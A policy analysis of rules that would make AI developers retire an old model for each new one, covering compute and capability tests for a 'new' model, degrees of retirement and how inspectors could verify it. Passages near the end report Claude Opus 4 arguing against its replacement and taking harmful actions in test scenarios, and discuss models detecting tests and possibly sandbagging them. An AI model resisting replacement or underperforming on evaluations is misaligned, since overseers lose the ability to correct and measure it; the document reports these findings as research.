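The MIRI draft treaty (Scher et al.) largely avoids the question of whether a model is new because it limits training itself. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$. Its limit for post-training is lower, at $10^{23}$ FLOP, presumably because a developer that starts from a capable model needs less computation to reach a dangerous one.

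The definitions on If Anyone Builds It separate pre-training from post-training mainly by their order, but if a model existed before the treaty, they count any training of it as post-training. Without this provision, the owner of a half-finished model could call further work a continuation of pre-training and use the higher pre-training limit. The provision gives the draft a fixed dividing date, much as SALT II had one for missile types.

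Each retraining in the example uses 90 times the post-training limit, so the draft would prohibit all three, even under the higher limit of $10^{24}$. The firm could try to divide one retraining into 90 runs of $10^{23}$ FLOP, and the definitions do not specify when one run ends and the next begins. But each run would need approval, and officials who had approved several for the same model could refuse the next. To avoid the approval process, the firm would need 900 runs of $10^{22}$.

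The draft also counts operations differently from the Commission, which counts them all equally, whatever their precision. The draft uses either the actual number of operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. A developer therefore can't lower its total by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. For work in formats longer than 16 bits, the draft's total could differ from the Commission's.

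### The three retrainings compared

The table assumes that the outside firm releases each retrained version to the public.

| Rule | First retraining | Second retraining | Third retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, original computation known, each retraining judged alone | Same model | Same model | Same model |
| EU, original computation known, retrainings added together | Same model | New model | Probably the same model as after the second |
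| EU, original computation unknown | New model | Probably the same model as after the first | Probably the same model as after the first |
| California, SB 53 | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| California, AB 2013 | Probably new documentation | Probably new documentation | Probably new documentation |
| New York, 2025 text | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
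| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| US export rule (rescinded) | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| MIRI draft | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Many of these results depend on the size of the model. If every figure were ten times larger, the original would take $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and each retraining $9 \times 10^{25}$. The EU result would stay the same if the firm knew the original model's compute, because each retraining would still use 30% of it. Under SB 1047, the model would have counted as new after every retraining, since each would use three times the fixed limit and cost about $100 million at $2 per H100-hour. Under SB 53, the model would be a frontier model from the start, and the firm would apparently become a frontier developer at the second retraining, when its own share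 of the compute passed $10^{26}$ FLOP.

### Why a test for duties is a poor test for counting

Under the EU rules, a developer's duties continue when a retrained model counts as the same model. The developer has to keep the documentation up to date for as long as the model is in use, and for models with systemic risk it has to keep assessing the risks. But under a replacement rule, a broad definition of "the same model" would let a developer keep improving one model for years without retiring any other.

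The laws also provide no count of the models in use. When the outside firm retrains a copy, the original developer still has its own version. If the firm keeps every version, four different sets of weights could be in service after the third retraining, although on one reading of the EU guidelines they are all one model. This doesn't matter for the Commission's purposes, because it only needs to know who is responsible for each version. But an inspector enforcing a one-for-one exchange would need to know whether each earlier version was still running.

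Duties also tend to begin when a model reaches other people. SB 53 requires its report when a developer makes a model available to third parties. The EU also counts internal use if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. But the AI Act's definition excludes models that a company uses only for research before release, even if they help to build its next model.

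The laws' aims explain most of these choices. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the California law is meant to prevent catastrophic risks, such as a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage. To do that, it is enough to know that a model is large and who developed it. The EU Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market to enforce the provider's duties, but not because a newer model has come out.

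Some of these rules would still help with setting a baseline. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass $10^{25}$ FLOP, which can be before training ends. The notice must give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. The Commission could compile these notices into a register of the largest models on the EU market, though providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

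A replacement rule could combine the EU's fraction with California's running total and apply to both developers and outside firms. In the example, the model would count as new at the second retraining, when the added computation reached 60% of the original. The firm would have to retire another model before using the retrained one. If the count then restarted from the new total of $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, the third retraining would add only 19%, and the firm would not have to retire another model until the fourth.

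## Where tests for a new model fail

Regulators could judge whether a changed model counts as new by how much compute was added, how much its weights changed, what it can do, or what its developer calls it. Each test gives wrong answers in some common cases. If the rule's aim is to limit how many powerful models are in use, a changed model should count as new when it can do substantially more than the version it came from.

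The name is the weakest test because the developer chooses it. If retirement depended on names, a developer could avoid ever retiring a model by giving its replacement the same name. Cursor, which makes AI coding software, has released models called Composer 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) says that version 1.5 came from the same pre-trained model as version 1. Composer 2 came from a different one, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's launch announcement didn't mention Kimi, and its use became known only after Moonshot employees examined Composer 2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

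### Small changes with large effects

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that Thomson Reuters made from Alibaba's open model Qwen3.5-397B. For the smaller change, called Snowdon, the company trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers to give it different values, which took $5.1 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP, or 210 chip-hours. The score for political neutrality rose from 51.5 to 85.3, while robustness fell from 66.7 to 42.2. The average over all the tests rose only from 73.0 to 73.6.

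Qwen3.5 uses 17 billion of its weights for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for the earlier Qwen3, training took about $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Snowdon's training added about 0.014% to that estimated compute. A test based on added compute or average capability would not count Snowdon as a new model, although it behaves very differently from Qwen3.5. That seems right for a replacement rule, but a safety regulator should still want to test Snowdon again.

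Distillation is a harder case because a small amount of training can add a lot of capability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 800,000 examples produced with its own far larger models. The trained model solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, compared with 47% when DeepSeek used long reinforcement learning on the same small model. DeepSeek didn't publish the compute for this step, but a similar experiment gives a rough idea. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute that went into the original Qwen model, and raised its AIME score from 27% to 50%.

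Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that regulators allow for a compute saving of up to about tenfold when a developer reuses another model in this way. Muennighoff's model would still be far below any plausible limit on added compute after a tenfold correction.

### Long training on an old base

Added compute works much better for long reinforcement learning. Cursor made Composer 1.5 by scaling up reinforcement learning 20-fold, until post-training had used more compute than the original pre-training. The score on Cursor's own coding test rose from 38.0 to 44.2, according to Techzine's *Cursor's advanced AI coding model has Chinese origins*.

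A test based on the share of weights changed could give the wrong answer about whether a model is new. Sagnik Mukherjee and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning typically changed only 5% to 30% of a model's weights, while ordinary fine-tuning changed most of them. The test could therefore rank months of reinforcement learning as a smaller change than an afternoon of fine-tuning.

Continued pre-training, in which a developer trains a finished model on more text, can use more or less compute than a given limit. Cursor combined it with reinforcement learning to make Composer 2. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that, according to a Cursor vice president, only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base model. That means Cursor added about three times the compute used for the base.

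Thomson Reuters' larger change, the Thomson model, also combined the two methods but used far less compute, at $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. That is about 12% of the estimate for Qwen3.5, well below the EU's one-third limit. The final run cost under $450,000. The average score rose from 73.0 to 78.5 and the score on a legal agent test from 70.6 to 85.7, but the coding score fell from 43.9 to 39.9. Chen and colleagues say this matches up to seven months of progress at the leading companies. They chose the tests, many of which cover legal work, so the claim may not hold for other kinds of work.

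A lower limit wouldn't reliably solve this. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest counting fine-tuning once it passes 15% of the original compute, because they found a significant gain of about 2% at 14.4%. Thomson got a larger gain with less added compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the gap between pre-trained and post-trained models depends on the task, so no single percentage of added compute corresponds to a fixed gain.

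### How much training now comes after pre-training

A few developers have given figures:

| Model | Release | Compute added after pre-training, relative to pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | About 5% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Roughly equal |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | More than 10% |
| Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | More than 100% |
| Composer 2 | March 2026 | About 300% |
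| Composer 2.5 | May 2026 | About 570% |

The last figure follows from Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which attributes 85% of the model's compute to additional training and reinforcement learning. This figure and the one for Composer 2 both include continued pre-training. Cursor also started from another developer's base model, so its shares are probably higher than those of companies that do their own pre-training.

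OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't routinely publish the split for their leading models. For small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) estimates that the most efficient share for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% of the total at 50 million weights to 28% at 680 million. Leading models are more than a thousand times larger, so extending that trend to them would be little more than a guess.

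Even published shares of compute can be hard to compare, because a share of chip-hours can differ from a share of operations. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pre-training. At the midpoints of these ranges, a developer that divides its chip-hours equally between the two does only a third of its operations in reinforcement learning. Developers also have to decide which work to count as reinforcement learning. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) divides the work into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the weights. For Thomson, running the models that scored the attempts took about 13% of the compute in the reinforcement-learning stages.

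### Merging, compression and tools

Merging combines the weights of several models without training them further. In a paper published in January 2025, researchers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI merged a Japanese-language model with two mathematics models, each with about 7 billion weights. The merged model solved 52% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, compared with 30% for the best of the three original models. The researchers used some compute to test candidate mixtures but none to train the merged model. Only a capability test would reliably identify such a model as new.

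Storing each of a model's weights in 8 bits instead of 16 changes almost every stored number, so a test that compares weights could classify the compressed model as new even if it performs almost as well as the original. Eldar Kurtic and colleagues ran more than 500,000 evaluations of compressed Llama models and found essentially no loss of accuracy with one 8-bit format and a loss of 1% to 3% with another. Compression also lets the same chips hold about twice as many copies of a model, and a limit on the number of models doesn't restrict the number of copies.

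Tools and longer reasoning can improve a model's results without changing its weights. When OpenAI let its o3 model run Python programs, its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 88.9% to 98.4%. On Cursor's coding test, GPT-5.5 scored 59.2% at its medium reasoning setting and 64.3% at a higher one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal compute per answer can usually replace about 99% of the training compute. Toby Ord's essay *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* identifies compute per answer and reinforcement learning as the two kinds of scaling that have replaced larger pre-training runs since late 2024.

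The table compares the results if a one-third limit applies to added compute, and if the weight test measures the share of weights changed.

| Case | Added compute | Change in weights | Measured capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune (Snowdon) | Same model | Probably new | Same model |
| Long reinforcement learning (Composer 1.5) | New | Possibly the same model | New |
| Continued pre-training and reinforcement learning (Thomson) | Same model | Probably new | New |
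| Distillation (Muennighoff) | Same model | Probably new | New |
| Merging (Sakana AI) | Same model | New | New |
| Compression | Same model | New | Same model |
| Tools or longer reasoning | Same model | Same model | Often new |

The weight test would also fail if it measured how much the weights changed instead of how many changed. A developer can reorder the units inside a model, which puts most weights in different positions but changes none of its answers. Weights are still useful for showing that something changed, because altering even one number gives the file a different digital fingerprint.

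### Splitting an update into small steps

If a large update would force a developer to retire a model, the developer can make many small updates instead. Cursor already trains Composer on users' reactions and releases an improved checkpoint, or saved version, several times a day. Suppose a developer made three updates a day, each using 0.1% of the original compute. Each would be far below a limit of one-third of that compute, but together they would pass it after 111 days.

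No technical event marks the end of one version either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers alternating between post-training and tests until the model meets their specifications. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) describes "unified" training, in which developers mix the data from the earlier stage into reinforcement learning. This gave better results than separate stages at small and large budgets, so it may spread. If it does, a limit that covered only "post-training" would be very hard to apply.

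A running total catches this if it follows the model's whole lineage. If $C$ is all the compute behind the last version that counted as new, and $c_i$ is the compute for each later training run that contributed to the current weights, the model is new once

$$\sum_i c_i > \frac{C}{3}.$$

Each training run should count once toward the limit, whichever branch it was on. Otherwise a developer could add 20% more training to each of two copies of a model and merge them into one with 40% more, without either branch passing the limit.

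Cumulative counting depends on records that outsiders rarely have. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, reports that a Cursor researcher avoided the question when people asked whether Composer 1 was a fine-tuned open model. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the chip-hours, model and data for each job, and whether the output feeds back into training. Those logs could supply most of a lineage record. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could keep the error in these disclosures to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

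An error of that size would still hide many small training runs. Training Thomson took about 88,000 chip-hours on Nvidia B200s, which is less than an hour's work for a company with 100,000 of them. Estimates of a single run can also differ widely. Chen and colleagues' total for Thomson is about 2.2 times what they would have got by assuming the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed throughout.

### What capability tests cost

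Capability tests catch cases that measuring compute misses, but their results are noisy. The AIME has only 30 problems a year across two papers. In Muennighoff's experiment, the score rose from 8 correct answers to 15, a gain of 23 percentage points. If the two results were independent samples, a gap of about 25 points could arise by chance. With 2,000 tasks, that margin would be about 3 points. The gain was probably real, because giving both versions the same problems reduces the noise and the model also improved on other tests.

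Running that many tasks is cheap. Cursor puts the cost of Composer 2.5 on its coding test at $0.44 a task, or about $900 for 2,000. Writing the tasks is much harder, because the model's developer must not see them beforehand. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that public coding tests often leak into training data, and that OpenAI stopped reporting results on one of them after finding that leading models could reproduce answers from memory. On that test, Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%, although the gap is much wider on more varied work.

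Replacing a worn-out test also makes new scores hard to compare with old ones. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's test in March 2026, but only 52.2 on a harder version that Cursor used in May. Composer 2.5 scored 63.2 on the harder version. Anyone who compared the published headline scores would see a gain of about 2 points instead of 11. Inspectors would therefore need to run both models on the same tasks, so somebody would have to keep a working copy of the old one.

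Models may also behave differently under test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models transcripts from tests and from real use. Shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell which was the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. This doesn't show that the model would deliberately do badly, but under a replacement rule its developer would want it to look no better than its predecessor, and could train it to fail on anything that resembled a test. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that a little fine-tuning on good examples often restored abilities that researchers had hidden. Inspectors could fine-tune a new model in this way before testing it, if the developer gave them enough access to the weights.

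### A combined test

The best-supported approach is to use compute for large changes and capability for small ones, with weights and names serving only to prompt a check:

- Any change to the weights of a model in service goes into a lineage record, with its parents and the compute used.
- The model counts as new once the cumulative compute passes one-third, whatever its test scores.
- Below one-third, inspectors test the model if the developer gives it a new name, merges it, trains it on another model's outputs, or has added more than 5% to its compute. They also test a random sample of smaller updates.
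- A tested model counts as new if its successes per failure on hidden tasks rise by more than 25%, and by more than chance could explain.

Measuring successes per failure makes gains easier to see on tests that are nearly saturated. A rise from 90% to 95%, for example, takes a model from 9 successes per failure to 19. On this measure Thomson improved by about 35%, if its average score is treated as a success rate, and Snowdon improved by 3%. The figures of 5% and 25% are only starting points, and regulators would have to adjust them after trying them on many past releases.

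To separate the model from its tools, inspectors should give both versions the same tools and the highest reasoning setting each supports. The rule would then not restrict gains from better tools or longer reasoning. A limit on chips would restrict some of those gains, since longer reasoning takes more computing power.

### Two release histories

Applied to Cursor's models, the combined test gives the same answer each time:

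| Release | Compute added | Successes per failure, before and after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 1.5 | At least 90% of Composer 1's total | 0.61 to 0.79 | New |
| Composer 2 | About 300% of Kimi K2.5's total | 0.79 to 1.58, compared with Composer 1.5 | New |
| Composer 2.5 | At least 67% of Composer 2's total | 1.09 to 1.72 | New |

The figure for Composer 1.5 assumes that its post-training used only slightly more compute than pre-training, and the figure for Composer 2.5 assumes that Cursor continued from Composer 2. If Cursor went back to Kimi K2.5, the added share would be much larger. Under the one-third test, Cursor would have had to retire something at each release, but it kept Composer 2 available when Composer 2.5 became the default in May. The frequent updates between releases might also have passed one-third at some point, but nobody outside the company could tell when.

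OpenAI's history is harder to judge because the company has not published the compute involved. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o as their base, and that post-training drove the gains for 18 months. OpenAI did say that o3 used about ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1. o3 would therefore exceed the one-third limit only if o1's reinforcement learning took more than about 3% or 4% of the compute used to train GPT-4o, depending on whether o3 started from GPT-4o or from o1. DeepSeek's figure for R1 was about 5%, so o3 could fall on either side of the limit.

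A capability test would count both o1 and o3 as new models, since GPT-4o solved about 12% of the 2024 AIME problems, o1 about 74% and o3 about 92%. GPT-5 is a less clear case. On a public coding test of about 500 tasks, o3 scored 69.1% and GPT-5 scored 74.9%. The ratio of successes to failures rose by a third, but the gain of 5.8 points is barely more than chance could produce. To decide whether GPT-5 is new, inspectors would need the compute records or a larger hidden test.

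### Cases left to judgement

One name can cover several models. OpenAI launched GPT-5 as a system that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. Officials would have to decide whether to count the system as one model or count each set of weights separately.

A small model distilled from a larger one by the same developer raises a similar difficulty. If it is weaker than the larger model, it does not extend what the developer's models can do, but it is another model to test and monitor. Whether it should count as a new model depends on whether the rule is meant to limit capability or the number of models that need oversight.

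Uneven gains are still harder to test for. A model could improve greatly at finding security flaws while getting slightly worse at everything else, much as Thomson gained in law and lost in coding. Inspectors could score each field separately, but if they checked 20 independent fields with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, they would have about a 64% chance of wrongly finding an improvement in at least one. They would do better to choose a few dangerous fields in advance and test those more thoroughly.

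## What it means to retire a model

Once a changed model counts as new, its developer has to retire an old one. Retiring a model can mean removing it from a product, ending all outside access to it, sealing its weights in storage, or deleting every copy.

| Degree of retirement | Who can still use the model | How it could return |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from one product | Customers of other products, and the developer | At once |
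| End of all outside access | The developer's own staff and systems | Within hours or days |
| Sealed storage | Nobody, while the seal holds | Within hours of someone breaking the seal |
| Deletion of every copy | Nobody | Only through new training |

### Leaving a product

Most of what companies call retirement is the first degree. OpenAI withdrew its 2024 model GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. It soon brought GPT-4o back because some paying users wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth (OpenAI, 2026). It withdrew GPT-4o again on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, though ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, so that could be several hundred thousand people. Some of them campaigned under the hashtag #keep4o, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o as It Consolidates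 ChatGPT Models*.

Business customers could still use GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Other companies' software can use it through OpenAI's programming interface (API) until 14 January 2027, according to OpenAI's list of planned shutdowns. That is 17 months after the first withdrawal, so a replacement rule would have to specify which of these dates counts.

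OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and withdrew it less than six months later, on 14 October, from ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex, but not from the API, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reports that Codex users could lose or keep the model depending on how they signed in. In mid-November OpenAI had still listed no date for removing the main model from the API, and approved customers were using a version for life-sciences research. A rule that counted removal from a product as retirement would have credited OpenAI with retiring a model that any paying developer could still use.

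A model can remain in service after its developer removes it from the API or formally retires it. The Decoder reports that GPT-4.5 stayed in ChatGPT until June 2026, after it had left the API. Anthropic formally retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that all paying users of the company's chatbot can still use the model and that others can request it through the API, so under a replacement rule it would still be in service.

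### Ending all outside access

The second degree of retirement ends all customer access to the model. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled GPT-4 Turbo and a version of GPT-3.5 for removal from the API on 23 October 2026. But OpenAI says developers can sometimes buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, so a rule would have to prohibit such private arrangements.

The developer can also keep using the model internally to write code, generate training data or score its next model's answers. A rule meant to reduce the number of models that evaluators have to watch would therefore have to cover internal use too.

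Customers need time to test a replacement. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires less, though it lists only three months for GPT-4o. If a rule required OpenAI to retire the old model on the day it launched the new one, it would have to announce the retirement six months before the launch. A more practical rule would let both models run for a fixed period.

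### Storage

In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of every model it has released, and of future models with significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights if Anthropic closes.

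Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights doesn't stop its staff from running a preserved model, so a replacement rule would need an extra safeguard, such as encrypting the weights with a key that the company and an inspector hold jointly. A rule that required deletion would force Anthropic to break the promise.

Sealed storage is a weak way to retire chips, because an owner who breaks the seal gains computing power. The gain is usually smaller with models, because a developer that already runs a better model gets little from bringing back an old one, and both would have to share the same chips. But bringing back a model would be very fast, since copying half a terabyte over a 10-gigabit connection takes around seven minutes.

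Keeping the old model for a while is also safer, because the replacement may have to be withdrawn. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and reverted it within days. That June, according to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after releasing it because automated monitoring had found more flagged content. Both times OpenAI needed a working earlier version. A rule could require sealed storage first and allow deletion only after the replacement has been in normal use for a few months.

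### Orders to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has required companies to delete models built with improperly obtained data. Its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, required the company to delete any algorithms or equations that came even partly from that data.

The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, is a clearer example. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition without properly telling them. The company had 90 days to delete every model and algorithm it had developed, in whole or in part, with users' biometric data. In 2022 the FTC obtained a similar order against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over data its Kurbo app had collected from children. The 2023 order against the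 pharmacy chain Rite Aid also required it to tell outside companies to delete its images and anything they had developed from them.

The FTC's order required fairly little proof that Everalbum had deleted the models. The company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC could demand records and interview staff, but the order didn't require an outside expert to look for remaining copies.

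A sworn statement may have been enough for Everalbum. The company, by then called Paravision, said it had already released a newer model that used none of the app's data, so it had little reason to secretly keep the old one. A developer forced to delete a model that still earned money would have a much stronger motive to keep a copy, and a rival government would have no way to prosecute its executives for perjury.

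Deletion remains an unusual remedy for large models. When Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books, the settlement required it to destroy the pirated files but not its models.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer can delete every copy of a model only if it controls every copy. OpenAI plans to remove the speech-transcription model whisper-1 from its API in February 2027, but it published Whisper's weights in 2022, so anyone can keep running the model. People who have copies can also repost a model after its official download is taken down. When the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face in 2024, users soon uploaded it again.

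Limits on chips wouldn't necessarily stop people from running such models. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, a language model it designed to run on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, such as an H100. Someone with the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities could run 16 copies.

Other companies also build on open weights. If Moonshot stopped using Kimi K2.5, Cursor would still have the Composer models it built from those weights.

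A replacement rule should give no credit for retiring an openly released model, unless the rule also binds the companies that host it. Inspectors could check whether large data centres had stopped serving the model, but small users would keep running it. If each open release permanently counted as one of the models its developer is allowed, developers would be discouraged from releasing models openly. Some supporters of the rule would welcome that, but many researchers would not.

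### What a successor inherits

Deleting a model doesn't delete what other models have learned from it. DeepSeek distilled a small Qwen model from the outputs of its R1 model. The Qwen model scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME, not far below R1's 79.8%. If every copy of R1 were deleted, the Qwen model would still reach about nine-tenths of R1's score.

A model's faults can also pass to its successor. Alex Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model could pick up another model's preference for owls by training on number sequences the other had generated, even though the sequences contained no reference to owls. This worked when both models started from the same base or closely matched ones, as is common when a developer trains a successor.

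If a rule applied the FTC's phrase "in whole or in part" to a retired model's outputs, it would cover this kind of inheritance. But it could also cover the replacement model, because developers often use an old model to produce or score training data for a new one. A rule that required developers to delete all descendants would then prohibit the replacement it was supposed to allow. It seems more sensible to record each model's descendants so that evaluators know which faults to look for.

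### Fewer models, but more dangerous ones?

The main objection to exchanging old models for new ones is that the new ones are usually more capable, so a rule could keep the number of models constant while the harm they could do increased. In its shutdown list, OpenAI recommends a newer model for almost every one it withdraws. For a GPT-5.5 model meant for cybersecurity work, it recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you".

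Suppose that an old model causes an expected harm of $h_{\text{old}}$ each year and its replacement causes $h_{\text{new}}$. Without a rule, adding the new model raises the total by $h_{\text{new}}$. With a one-for-one rule, the increase is

$$h_{\text{new}} - h_{\text{old}}.$$

If the new model is ten times as dangerous as an old one, the rule prevents only a tenth of the increase, and the developer would have to retire ten old models to keep the total level. Even that assumes that harms add up. If one model in service can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, that danger stays the same however many models without that ability are retired.

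A developer would also choose which models to give up. OpenAI's list in November had 34 entries due to shut down between December 2026 and April 2027, including several for speech and images. If the rule only counted models, OpenAI could retire a transcription model it already planned to shut down and release a new flagship in its place. If each launch used up a place, developers might save their places for large jumps in capability instead of releasing smaller improvements, which would give evaluators less warning.

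A more capable model isn't always more dangerous to its users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) described the model as the company's smartest so far, with its strongest safeguards. In October 2025 OpenAI reported that clinicians had found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This was the company's own comparison, but it suggests that keeping GPT-4o in service meant worse answers for some users in such conversations.

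Keeping old models safe also takes work. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists evaluation and safety monitoring among the burdens that each additional model creates. A team that can run 1,000 tests a month could run 50 on each of 20 models, or 100 on each of 10. Instead of retiring an old model, a developer can also put newer safeguards around it. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI began sending sensitive conversations from some of ChatGPT's other models to GPT-5 Instant, which it had trained to respond better to people in distress.

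So replacing an old model with a new one probably reduces the risk of some everyday harms, where newer safeguards matter most, and increases the risk of catastrophic ones, where capability matters more. Many people who want to slow AI worry mainly about catastrophes, and the objection seems right for them. A new model would need to pass its own safety assessment before entering service, no matter how many old ones its developer had retired.

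### Reasons to keep old models

Researchers need old models to repeat experiments and compare generations of models. In March 2023, OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to its original Codex models, which around 100 academic papers had used, according to the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. After complaints, OpenAI kept access open for researchers. Inspectors would also need old models for their capability tests.

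Some users depend on a particular model even when a newer one scores better. In the forum thread *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*, a programmer complained that newer models did not match GPT-5.3-Codex's balance of reasoning, speed and cost, and described using an API key to keep access to it. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of public access rise roughly in proportion to the number of models, so serving everyone's favourite would be expensive.

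Anthropic also cites safety as a reason to be careful about retirement. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement, especially by a model with different values, and sometimes took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other way to resist. Under a replacement rule, models would routinely face replacement. Anthropic hopes that gentler retirement practices will help, but it hasn't shown that preserving weights changes how models behave.

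The other reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. The company now interviews models before retiring them and records their stated preferences, without promising to act on them. Opus 3 expressed a wish to keep sharing its reflections, so Anthropic began publishing its essays weekly. Anthropic acknowledges that a model's answers can depend on the context of the interview, which makes them weak evidence of what, if anything, the model wants. But deletion is irreversible and storage is cheap, so even a small chance that models have interests is a reason to keep the weights.

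Keeping retired models in sealed storage, with a narrow exemption for research, would address most of these concerns. Approved researchers could run a retired model on a fixed number of chips at a monitored site, but they could not use it for commercial work or train new models on its outputs. Users who had built their work around the model would still lose access to it.

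## How the retirement of a model could be verified

If a developer tells inspectors that it has replaced model A with model B, the inspectors would want to know whether the model in service is B, whether B is just A with a few changes, and whether anyone still runs A. If the developer cooperates, they can check the first two with methods that researchers have tested, mostly on fairly small open models. Nobody can prove that every copy of A is gone, so a rule could require only evidence that A isn't running on any chip the inspectors know about.

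### Registering a fingerprint and rerunning a sample

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint. Nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the weights or, in practice, construct a different file that matches it. A developer can therefore register B's fingerprint without revealing B's weights, and can't later claim to have declared some other model. The check would have five steps:

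1. Before B enters service, the developer saves the weights in an agreed file format and registers their fingerprint. It also registers the settings that affect B's answers, such as the number of bits per weight.
2. The developer logs each request, the answer, and the seed that fixes the software's random choices. Every day it gives the inspectors a fingerprint of the log, so that it can't rewrite the log afterwards.
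3. The inspectors pick logged requests at random.
4. On computers that both sides trust, they load B's weights and check that the fingerprint matches the register.
5. They run B on the chosen requests with the same settings and seeds, and compare the results with the log.

Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so every compressed or retrained version needs its own entry. Cursor's Composer could need several entries a day.

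The trusted computers are the hardest part to arrange between rival countries. Baker and colleagues describe them as small clusters that each side can physically secure, and say they still have to be built. A domestic regulator could probably keep the computers in a locked room at the developer's data centre.

### Why identical runs give different answers

Chips round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the chip is handling. A tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer then diverges. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model was given the same prompt 1,000 times, with random choice switched off, and produced 80 different answers.

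Their solution is to give the inspectors' copy of B the logged answer instead of letting it write a new one. At each position, the inspectors calculate which token B would have chosen next, given the logged text so far, so one disagreement doesn't affect the rest. B gives each possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The software adds random noise $g_i$, multiplied by a "temperature" $T$ that controls how varied the answers are, and picks the token with the highest total. The seed fixes the noise, so the inspectors can reproduce it. If the log shows token $t$ and the inspectors get $\hat{t}$, the discrepancy is

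$$(\ell_{\hat{t}} + T g_{\hat{t}}) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

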